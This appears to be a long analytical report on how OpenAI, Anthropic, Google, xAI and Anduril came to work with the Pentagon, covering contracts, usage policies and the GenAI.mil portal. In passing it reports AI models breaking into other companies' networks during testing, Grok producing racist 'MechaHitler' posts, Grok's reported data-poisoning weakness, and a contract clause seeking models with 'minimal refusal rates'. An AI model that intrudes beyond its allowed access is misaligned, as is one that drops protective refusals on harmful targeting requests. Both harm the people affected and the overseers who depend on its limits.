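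This suggests that OpenAI changed its policy to fit work it had already begun, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Pentagon had also worked around the ban by experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft as early as 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, which cited Wired. As with Scale and Llama, military users tried a lab's model through another company while the lab's published policy still forbade military use.

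OpenAI could have permitted cybersecurity and veterans' health work with a narrow exception, but it removed the whole phrase. A spokesperson would not tell The Intercept whether the rule against harm still covered all military use, but confirmed that the policy prohibited any use of the technology, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new text put legality ahead of safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, predicted that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development "narrowly defined". She considered that distinction disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

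### The October 2024 statement

On October 24, 2024, the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI (2024) set out its position the same day. OpenAI argued that democracies should lead the development of AI because AI could strengthen or undermine democratic values. It said that countries sharing those values could use AI to protect people, deter adversaries and perhaps prevent wars. OpenAI presented this work as part of its mission to spread the benefits of AI widely.

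According to the statement, OpenAI's product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use against the usage policy and against democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. These four values are so broad that it is hard to think of a lawful Pentagon project they would clearly exclude. The usage policy was more restrictive, since it still forbade harming people, destroying property and developing weapons.

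OpenAI gave mild examples of suitable work. It was already helping the US Agency for International Development with paperwork and Los Alamos National Laboratory with bioscience research, and it suggested that it might later help with logistics, translation or the study of civilian harm. It did not mention air defense, but six weeks later it announced the partnership with Anduril.

### What a drone defense has to do

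Air-defense radars are designed to detect fast, high-flying jets, but small drones fly low and slowly. They are also cheap enough for an attacker to send many at once. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes the defender's task as a "kill chain", a series of steps that troops usually have only minutes to complete.

Defenders must first detect the drone, which is often the hardest step. Each type of sensor misses something. Radar can follow several targets at long range, but it often mistakes clutter for drones and reveals its own position. Microphones are cheap but have a short range. Radio receivers can pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, and sometimes locate both, but they can't find a drone that flies itself. Cameras can show a drone's model, unless there is fog or cloud. A good system therefore uses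 one sensor to direct another. If a microphone picks up a motor, for example, the system can point a camera or radar in that direction.

The system then has to track the object and determine whether it is hostile. Software can compare the object's speed, sound, radio signal and appearance with a catalog of known drones, though this is less useful when both sides fly the same commercial models. Pettyjohn and Campbell single out identification as a step that AI could speed up.

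If the drone is hostile, the defenders must choose how to stop it. Jamming its radio link may work unless the drone is autonomous. A rocket costs less than $20,000 and a short-range missile costs $450,000 to $1 million, so the wrong choice can use up the supply of expensive missiles on cheap drones. Finally, the defenders check whether they stopped the drone and decide whether to attack again.

Anduril's Lattice software already linked many of these steps. MIT Technology Review's *We saw a demo of the new AI system* (2024) describes a demonstration its reporter watched at a California test site in late November 2024. A camera tower detected a truck approaching a base and marked it as a possible threat. Lattice gave the operator the option to send a surveillance drone, and after one click the drone flew itself to the truck and kept it in view when hills blocked the tower's camera. Someone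 then got out of the truck and launched a drone. Lattice labeled that drone a threat too and gave the option to send an attack drone, which locked on to the target and could ram it after one more click. Anduril stopped there because it was not allowed to bring down drones at the site.

### What OpenAI and Anduril each brought

Lattice could already detect a drone and send another to intercept it, so OpenAI's models had to add something else. Anduril (2024) said the companies would explore how the models could "rapidly synthesize time-sensitive data", reduce the work of human operators and give them a clearer view of the situation. A spokesperson told Defense One that the models would help turn battlefield data into usable information for operators and analysts (*Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, 2024).

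The companies did not say exactly where in the kill chain a model would run. The most plausible place is between the sensors and the operator's decision. A model could combine conflicting reports, compare them with earlier attacks and explain in plain words why an object looked hostile. A general language model is poorly suited to aiming an interceptor, which requires fast, specialized software.

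Anduril contributed its "library of data on CUAS threats and operations" (CUAS means counter-unmanned aircraft systems), which it said OpenAI's models would train on. A model trained mainly on public text has learned from few records of how a hostile drone appears on radar or how operators responded. Such a library also needs constant updating as new drones appear, and a company with sensors at military bases is well placed to do that. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) reports that OpenAI would use the data to train its software "for these defense systems". That sounds like a specialized model, as Claude Gov is, and doesn't imply that Anduril's data would go into ChatGPT.

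Even a model that only summarizes can affect who gets shot at, because language models sometimes state false things fluently, and an operator with a few minutes to act may have no time to check a summary against the raw sensor data. In November 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said that most AI systems on offer "aren't yet technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Anduril said its data network would supply information without recommending actions. But in the demonstration Lattice labeled the threat and proposed a response, so the operator only decided whether to accept it.

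### Results so far

Two years later, there is no public evidence that the partnership has put an OpenAI model into a working drone defense. Anduril has made progress with two defense systems, but it may have built both without OpenAI. In October 2025 the Army chose Anduril as the winner of a competition for counter-drone fire control, the technology that directs weapons onto targets (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). In 2026 Anduril showed an AI "battle manager" for air and missile defense at a US military exercise in the Pacific and said it was the first of its kind delivered to the department (Defence Connect, *Anduril demonstrates AI-powered Battle Manager during Valiant Shield 2026*).

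OpenAI soon had less need for a contractor to reach the Pentagon. It won a direct award in June 2025 and agreed in February 2026 to put its models on classified networks. The limits it cited for that work were much narrower than its 2023 policy. A spokesperson listed three bans for The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Those terms would probably allow a drone defense in which a person approves each shot.

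### Objections from OpenAI's staff

OpenAI employees raised concerns on internal forums the day the deal was announced, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which summarized messages seen by the Washington Post. Some asked how OpenAI would keep Anduril from using the technology against aircraft with people in them, or for other military purposes. One thought the company was playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Others supported the deal.

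Executives replied that the work was purely defensive, but staff had reason to doubt that it would stay limited to drone defense. The companies' announcement listed "legacy manned platforms" (older crewed aircraft) among the aerial threats facing US forces, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described anti-drone systems as the partnership's "initial focus". Software that identifies hostile drones can probably be adapted to identify other targets, and Anduril also makes lethal drones.

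The deal is also hard to reconcile with the usage policy. Drone defenses are built to destroy an enemy's property, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) calls such equipment "defensive counter-UAS weapon systems". OpenAI could answer that its model would only inform the person using the weapon, and that saving soldiers' lives is consistent with a rule against harming people. Yet its October summary of the policy contained no exception for defensive weapons. Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military rules. Shoker's *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* describes "significant confusion" about military uses and says the public knows little about the labs' defense contracts.

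### Should democracies lead?

OpenAI's executives also defended the deal on principle, telling staff that democratically elected governments needed access to the best technology and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Anduril applied the same reasoning to China in its announcement, warning that the United States could lose the technological edge its security had relied on for decades.

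This is a reasonable case against a total ban. If China equips its forces with AI and American labs refuse to help the Pentagon, they do little to keep AI out of war and may leave US soldiers less protected. Drone defense is also one of the easier military uses to justify. But some employees pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies, so supplying a democracy does not guarantee that only democracies will benefit. The argument also has no clear limit, since it would justify helping with offensive weapons just as well. And if every lab and government believes its rivals will go ahead anyway, each has a reason to move faster.

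OpenAI later gave more attention to controls on the democratic state. Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that these deployments must reinforce democratic accountability and human judgment. In the accompanying principles, OpenAI acknowledges that it "is not elected" and offers to help oversight bodies understand how agencies use AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* warns that small teams using "paper-era methods" cannot review systems that work at machine speed. Oversight is a better answer to the worry about misuse than the claim that democracies should win, but it depends on whether legislators and inspectors can see what the military does with the models.

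### State demand or commercial motive

The argument about democracies does not explain why OpenAI changed course in 2024, because the United States was already competing with China while OpenAI still banned military use. The explanation is either government demand or OpenAI's interest in a new market.

Government demand probably explains more of the January rewording. OpenAI already had a DARPA project that its rules seemed to forbid, and the Pentagon had set up a task force on generative AI in August 2023. Government demand also explains why the first big defense partnership concerned drones. Militias had been using drones to attack US forces in the Middle East since October 2023, and the Pentagon's spending on weapons and equipment that could stop drones had more than doubled from an estimated $4.8 billion in 2015. On December 3, 2024, the CDAO gave Anduril a three-year contract for its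 data network. Anduril and OpenAI announced their partnership the next day. Defense One suggested that the partnership might be connected with Anduril's new $100 million Pentagon contract, apparently the one awarded the day before.

The Pentagon had wanted better drone defenses since the Islamic State began using drones against US forces in 2016, but OpenAI's interest in selling to it was newer. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described that effort in October 2024, a week before OpenAI published its principles. That year OpenAI hired Katrina Mulligan, who had worked with the Army and on President Obama's National Security Council. She later told a conference that developing AI safely "means we have to partner with government", according to The Washington Times (2025).

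OpenAI's competitors were also moving into defense work. GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* noted that the Anduril deal came only weeks after the announcements by Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI was not necessarily copying them, since such partnerships take time to negotiate and all three companies could see the same growing market. Nothing public suggests that officials asked OpenAI to partner with Anduril. The government's needs made the work attractive, but commercial motive explains why OpenAI took it up when it did better than a government request does.

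### Who directed the work

OpenAI and Anduril did not disclose who paid whom. The Pentagon was paying Anduril, and some of that money may have reached OpenAI, but there is no sign that OpenAI depended on it to train its models.

The military's needs influenced the technical goals more directly than they did with Llama, a general-purpose model, because OpenAI was to train models on military data for one military task. But Anduril and OpenAI proposed that task themselves, and there is no evidence that officials specified what OpenAI's general models should be able to do.

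OpenAI wrote its own conditions of use and decided how to interpret them. OpenAI's employees could object to the partnership but could not veto it. In their announcement, the companies promised "robust oversight" and protocols for trust and accountability, but they did not publish the protocols. OpenAI could also have refused the partnership. It had banned military work for years without any known penalty, and Anduril could have approached another lab.

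The partnership can hardly have sped up the development of GPT-4o or o1, the models named in the announcement. OpenAI had already released GPT-4o and a preview of o1, and it released the full o1 the day after the announcement. The partnership may have led OpenAI to work on drone defense sooner, but there is no public evidence that it sped up the release of a later general-purpose model or shortened that model's safety testing.

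## The four prototype agreements of summer 2025

In the summer of 2025 the CDAO signed prototype agreements directly with four of the labs. OpenAI's came in June, and the office announced those with Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. Each had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. The public learned little else about the terms for more than a year. In July 2026, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to the Pentagon that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for its AI tools.

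Two months later, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract paperwork, which it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had blacked out much of the text, but the legible parts are the most detailed public evidence of what the Pentagon and the labs agreed to do for each other.

### What the Pentagon wanted

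The official notices of the four awards are almost identical. Each lab was to develop prototypes for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the kind of office work any large organization does. CDAO added that it wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which software takes actions as well as producing text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* used the example of planning a vacation, where a generative model can suggest an itinerary, while an agent can book the hotel with your credit card. The military had already tried agents on staff work. It severely restricted, but did not ban, projects that would let software use lethal force without a person's authorization.

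The CDAO was already offering Pentagon staff commercial language models through an Army service and inside the department's data platforms, so the Pentagon did not need these agreements just to provide chatbots. It wanted the labs' own engineers to help apply the technology, and the companies to become better able "to understand and address critical national security needs". The second aim goes beyond an ordinary purchase because the supplier is meant to learn from the customer.

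The labs described the work in different ways. OpenAI stressed "administrative operations", according to The Washington Times, although the Pentagon's notice for the same agreement put warfighting first. Anthropic planned to work with department teams to fine-tune Claude's outputs on military data, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. Google was to supply AI agents and infrastructure, including the chips it designs for training models, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. xAI offered to build custom models for national security and provide security-cleared engineers, according to Mathews (2025) in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*.

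### Two million dollars each

The Pentagon committed little money at the start. According to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), it obligated $1,999,998 to each of the three July recipients. It had obligated the same sum to OpenAI in June. The four obligations came to just under $8 million, or 1 percent of the combined $800 million ceiling. The Pentagon would reach that ceiling only if it exercised every option in all four agreements, which Breaking Defense noted was not guaranteed.

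Public records suggest that OpenAI's agreement had barely grown nine months later. HigherGov's database entry for the award, *HQ08832590012*, still listed about $2.0 million in obligations at the end of March 2026. The potential end date had been extended by a year, to June 2027, and the potential value had risen by one dollar. The entry may be incomplete, since it lists a potential value of about $2 million, while the official notice listed $200 million. By then, U.S. Cyber Command had committed more to OpenAI than the CDAO did at signing, through a one-year, $3.5 million agreement for "AI platform training" signed in October 2025, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*.

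The legal form of the agreements may have mattered more to the labs than the first payment. HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as competed and gives a nontraditional contractor's participation as its legal basis, so OpenAI did not have to cover a third of the cost. A successful prototype could lead directly to a production contract. The chance of a much larger sale gave each lab a reason to keep the Pentagon happy beyond the initial $2 million.

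### Information in both directions

All four agreements allow the Pentagon to give the labs datasets for testing models on military uses, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. A lab would normally see little of this. Some of it is secret, and even the unclassified part could help a company decide what to offer its biggest potential government customer.

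In return, the labs agreed to comment on the Pentagon's plans for frontier AI, brief officials on how their models perform and how others use them, and predict where the technology is heading. Under its agreement, Google is to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy" on AI and brief officials on how adversaries use it. OpenAI had announced part of this arrangement in June 2025, when it said its new government program would give agencies insight into its future plans.

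Some of the exchange would take place in seminars, including several that Google would lead on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy staff from all four labs would also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined situation and decide what they would do at each stage. An exercise might start with a cyberattack by AI agents and let officials find out which decisions they had not prepared for.

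The agreements also required the labs to forecast the dangers that their own next models might bring, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce those dangers in advance. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### Which terms could steer a lab

Much of this is ordinary support for a large customer. Companies that buy complicated software expect training, performance data and some idea of what the supplier will sell next year. In an amendment on February 27, 2026, OpenAI also promised to place engineers with military commands. That is a familiar service too, though military commands are an unusual place to provide it. The tabletop exercises are harder to classify because the labs would learn from them too, but their obvious purpose is to prepare officials.

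When the labs advise on strategy, any steering runs from the companies to the state. A lab that helps the Pentagon decide how to adopt frontier AI has a commercial interest in the decision and is unlikely to recommend buying less. Consulting four competitors may expose advice that favors one company's product, but it offers less protection against advice that favors the whole industry.

Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected most strongly to the risk forecasting. She told The Intercept that the labs had so far given little evidence for their forecasts and tended to emphasize risks that served their own interests, such as an AI arms race. She also doubted that the labs were fit to help design safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks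 during testing. Khlaaf considered it a conflict of interest for companies to report the risks of their own products and wanted independent assessments instead.

The Pentagon still has a good reason to ask the labs, because nobody else knows as much about models still in training. A lab's forecast can be useful if officials have the staff to check it, which was doubtful in 2025. The Pentagon had recently cut its operational testing office, and experts questioned whether the CDAO still employed anyone who worked mainly on responsible AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*.

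The test datasets could give the Pentagon some influence over the labs, because developers score models on tasks with known answers and tend to improve what they can measure. Suppose a lab's newest model does badly on a thousand intelligence analysis problems from the Pentagon. The lab's engineers can train the model on similar examples and test it again. Doing this to a separate copy for military users produces a specialized product like Claude Gov. But if the lab adds the Pentagon's problems to the tests it uses to judge every new model, officials will have influenced what it builds for everyone.

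The mission briefings could also affect timing, since their stated purpose in the contracts is "to inform development / release of technologies". After hearing about a new threat, a lab might develop some ability sooner or bring forward a release. The provision allows the Pentagon to share information, but nothing in the published passages requires a lab to act on it or gives officials a say over a training run or a release date.

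The Pentagon hoped the work would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models", meaning repeated rounds of use, feedback and improvement. All four labs' contracts include this phrase and list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas for the work. This is the broadest sign in the documents that the Pentagon wanted to influence the technology itself. However, the published text does not make clear whether "frontier AI models" means the labs' general models or versions adapted for the military. The Pentagon's influence would also be hard to detect in intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, because businesses already pay for models that can analyze long documents and find flaws in software.

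Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in military conflict, thought the documents showed much closer cooperation than the public had known. She told The Intercept that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also thought the contracts cast doubt on the labs' public limits, because OpenAI and Anthropic had spoken of firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after agreeing to work on "autonomous systems".

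Goodfriend is right about the closeness, at least on paper, because the datasets and briefings would involve the labs in the military's problems in a way that selling access to a chatbot does not. The charge of inconsistency is weaker, because "autonomous systems" can include supply vehicles and surveillance drones, and Anthropic prohibited only fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also gave up a follow-up deal rather than drop its limits, which is hard to explain if those limits meant nothing. But the term "autonomous systems" is vague enough to include weapons, and the public cannot tell from the released text where the prototype work stopped.

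Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company's tools supported "legitimate national security work", including cyber defense, and that its signed agreement contained the red lines it had announced. He addressed the doubt about contractual limits but not the concerns about information sharing or risk forecasting. The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT.

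### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a released version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, that expanded the 2025 agreement. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't specify the problem sets or the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing.

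A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. OpenAI denies that the version it signed contained the clause. Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" OpenAI says that the released document seems to be an early draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it.

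The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled "draft". When its reporters asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

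Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, then contacted The Intercept. He said the document might be a draft, but he wasn't sure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped responding. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the government would share the correct one, but gave no definite date. OpenAI did not provide the full contract either.

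The lawyer's first answer is strong evidence for The Intercept's original reading, since confirming the status of a document is a routine part of such a lawsuit. But the lawyer may have relied on the same mistaken file as the officials who released it. OpenAI's denial is specific, and the signed text would show whether it is true. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, made a narrower denial, saying that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would be true even if an earlier, since-replaced version had contained the phrase. The amendment of February 27 has the same heading on mission models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

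There is therefore no proof that OpenAI accepted the clause or built a model to meet it. The evidence that the Pentagon asked for it is much stronger, because OpenAI itself says the department proposed the wording. Officials tried to write a model's behavior into a contract, which is a more direct intervention than anything known about Llama or the Anduril partnership.

The request for "minimal" refusals was less unusual than it sounds, since Anthropic had already built Claude Gov to refuse less when handling classified material. But some refusals protect people. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, but a model with minimal refusals might comply.

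Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards" on the model. That may go too far, because labs have safeguards other than refusals. But on the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic's only technical limit on Claude Gov is the model's training. If a lab in that position trained most refusals out of its model, it would rely almost entirely on the Pentagon to obey the contract.

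Khlaaf was also uneasy about companies writing the safeguards at all, because she regards decisions about targeting and restraint in war as obligations of the state. That objection would apply however strict the safeguards were. In a democracy, it supports having legislators or independent bodies set the rules, which they could hardly do for a clause whose final wording the public cannot read.

### How xAI was chosen

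The award to xAI attracted far more criticism than the other three. About a week before the Pentagon announced the contract, an update led xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make racist comments, praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed posts and promised stronger safeguards. The company apologized days before the announcement, according to AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025). More than 30 advocacy groups later urged the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal systems.

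The other concern was Elon Musk, xAI's founder and chief executive. He had spent months leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a government effort to cut federal spending, including by canceling contracts. In that role he had access to sensitive information about federal contracting, according to *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), a press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The release also quotes a former Pentagon contracting official, who said the xAI deal "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months.

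Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September 2025, calling the xAI contract "uniquely troubling". She asked whether officials had discussed it with Musk while he worked for the government, whether DOGE had reviewed it, and who would be responsible if Grok caused a security failure. She also worried that xAI might use government data to gain an advantage over competitors, which could make it harder for the Pentagon to change suppliers. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop only that it answers members of Congress directly. xAI did not comment.

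There are reasons to doubt that Musk's connections explain the award. He had left the government by then and was quarreling in public with President Trump, who had threatened in June to cancel all of Musk's companies' federal contracts. AIQ Phase LLC, the company listed in the official notice and apparently xAI's contracting arm, received the same $1,999,998 as the others. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists the award as openly competed. The Pentagon also had a reason to want a fourth supplier, since it would then depend less on any one of them.

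None of this explains why xAI joined so late, or how much the Pentagon knew about Grok's reliability when it signed. In a March 2026 letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) cited Wall Street Journal reports that a classified National Security Agency review had found security concerns particular to Grok. Government testers had reportedly found it more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI had written internal memos about Grok's safety and, according to the same reports, resigned partly because the department treated safety as an afterthought.

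If Musk's influence did win the contract, that would be favoritism toward a supplier. It would matter for honest government, but it would be weak evidence of state direction, because a company can get a contract through connections and still decide for itself what to build. The reports about Grok raise a separate concern, that a Pentagon in a hurry to adopt AI may accept a weaker product. Its demand would then do little to make the labs compete on safety.

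### How far the agreements steer the labs

The Pentagon paid from its research budget, but it committed too little to finance a frontier model. OpenAI alone was then earning revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had paid up to the agreements' full ceilings, the labs would still have depended on investors and commercial customers. The hope of a production contract could influence a lab more than the money it had received, though there is no public sign that this hope changed any lab's training plans.

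These agreements come closer to state direction of technical goals than the earlier deals with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Pentagon could supply tests and describe military problems, and it tried to specify how often a model should refuse, all of which are ways to influence a model during development. But the documents describe only one model in any detail, a specialized one for national security, and no public evidence shows that officials chose an ability for the next general version of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

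The labs and the Pentagon seem to have bargained over the conditions of use in 2025. Anthropic kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. If OpenAI's account of P00003 is accurate, OpenAI could also reject a term the Pentagon wanted and still keep its contract. A lab could also have stayed out, as Meta did, and the government is not known to have penalized any company for not taking part. A much harsher dispute came later, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for an expanded deal and the government tried to exclude it from federal work.

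The CDAO's stated goal was to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, not the development of new models. The awards changed how some of the labs were organized. OpenAI gathered its government work into a new program (OpenAI, 2025), and xAI launched "Grok for Government" on the day of its award. The briefings gave officials a chance to ask for earlier releases. No released passage records such a request, and there is no public evidence that any of the four labs moved up a training run or shortened its safety testing because of one.

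## Google: from the Maven protest to the Pentagon's AI portal

In 2018, Google gave up a Pentagon AI contract because its employees objected, even though the work was legal and management wanted it. Google signed one of the four prototype agreements in July 2025, and by 2026 its employees could no longer stop military work of this kind.

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Military drones record far more video than analysts can watch. The Pentagon started Project Maven to have software review some of it, and Google's contract was to help build AI that could pick out objects, such as vehicles, in the footage. Many employees feared that this would help the military choose targets. As Nolan (2026) recalls in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, staff signed an open letter and management at first held firm. Several employees resigned, the revolt grew,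 and management gave in, announcing in June 2018 that Google would not renew the contract.

Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list covered technologies likely to cause "overall harm", weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

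This was narrower than OpenAI's early ban on all military use. Google could still sell the Pentagon cloud storage or office software. The words "principal purpose" also left room for argument about general-purpose technology. For example, a language model that summarizes reports is not mainly a weapon, even if some of the reports concern targets. In November 2021, Wired reported that Google was seeking closer ties with the Pentagon, in an article that Senator Markey's office later cited.

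### Dropping the weapons pledge

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the passage of its AI principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue", as Love, Solon and Alba reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025). This removed its commitments on weapons and surveillance. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google now promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

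The old list named things Google would not build, so outsiders could check a contract against it. The new text describes a process that Google carries out and judges for itself. A contract for a targeting system might well have broken the 2018 promise, but under the 2025 wording Google would only have to conclude that it had supervised the work properly. The "user goals" in the new text are the Pentagon's own when the Pentagon is the user. The reference to international law still rules out some work, though the law of war already binds the US military.

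Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the revision in a blog post. They wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that they also described a "global competition" for "AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. OpenAI and Meta had made much the same argument a few months earlier.

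Neither reason fully explains the deletion. New technology may justify revising a seven-year-old text, but it doesn't show why Google had to remove these two commitments. Google could also have helped democratic governments in many ways without changing the list. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, complained that the blog post barely acknowledged the change. His office described as "vague" the post's closest reference to it, a commitment to pursue AI responsibly throughout development and deployment.

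Another Fortune (2025) article noted that Google made the change weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing may suggest that Google wanted to please the new administration, but officials are not known to have asked for the change. Google also had a commercial reason, since its competitors had just begun announcing defense partnerships.

### What staff do with GenAI.mil

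The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its internal portal for commercial AI models, on December 9, 2025. The first model on it was Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud (2025) said would be available to 3 million civilian and military personnel. The portal handles sensitive unclassified information, up to Impact Level 5 (IL5). Google's 2018 principles would hardly have prevented this sale, because most of the work is administrative.

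Service members interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* used Gemini for emails, performance reviews, award nominations and written orders. An infantry corporal drafted standard operating procedures for his company and found that the model covered points he hadn't considered. A reservist asked for 60-day training plans and got usable drafts that lacked military terminology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, cited an annual report to Congress that would take five hours to draft instead of 200, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Legislators use such reports to check on the department, so an error that nobody catches could mislead them.

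Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every department employee to start using the portal immediately. His launch memo proposed using it to write documents and do research, according to Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*. A pop-up on employees' computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and some Army staff wondered whether hackers had sent it.

Training lagged behind. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that he would not use the portal until someone explained which tasks it was for. A defense official complained that Gemini drew on stored web pages by default, which could contaminate work that needed verifiable sources. The official added that untrained users would not know to turn this off. Google pointed to a document on how it selects sources but did not answer detailed questions. Six months later, 50,000 people had signed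 up for training, and there was still a waiting list.

The military already had its own chatbots. By February 2026 the Air Force was retiring one, NIPRGPT, in favor of GenAI.mil, and the Navy had made the new portal mandatory, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Army kept its existing tools. One official had said in December that people were "furious" because the portal could do less than NIPRGPT. Giving up its own tools makes the military more dependent on the labs.

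### How many people use it

GenAI.mil had more than a million unique users within two months of its launch, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. That count doesn't separate people who tried the portal once from people who rely on it. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 1.3 million users had entered 57 million prompts. That is an average of about 44 prompts per user over five and a half months, or fewer than two a week.

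Three weeks later Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". This is hard to believe, because even at one prompt a day each, they would match the portal's first 57 million prompts in under six weeks. At about the same time, CDAO more cautiously wrote that 1.6 million people "have used" the portal.

James Mazol, a senior research official, gave a more useful breakdown in September, saying that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Two days later, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Weekly users cannot outnumber all the people who have ever used the portal, so either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials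 were counting different things.

Officials say about 80,000 people at the department previously used generative AI, so even half a million regular users would be a large increase. The increase is weaker evidence that the models do the work well, because Hegseth had ordered everyone to use them. The published totals also do not show how much time staff saved or how often they had to correct mistakes.

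### Three models on one portal

Google had the portal almost to itself for nearly nine months. The Pentagon announced in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT, and OpenAI later expected a debut in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok joined the same day. Officials had also planned to add Claude, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon ended that plan (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

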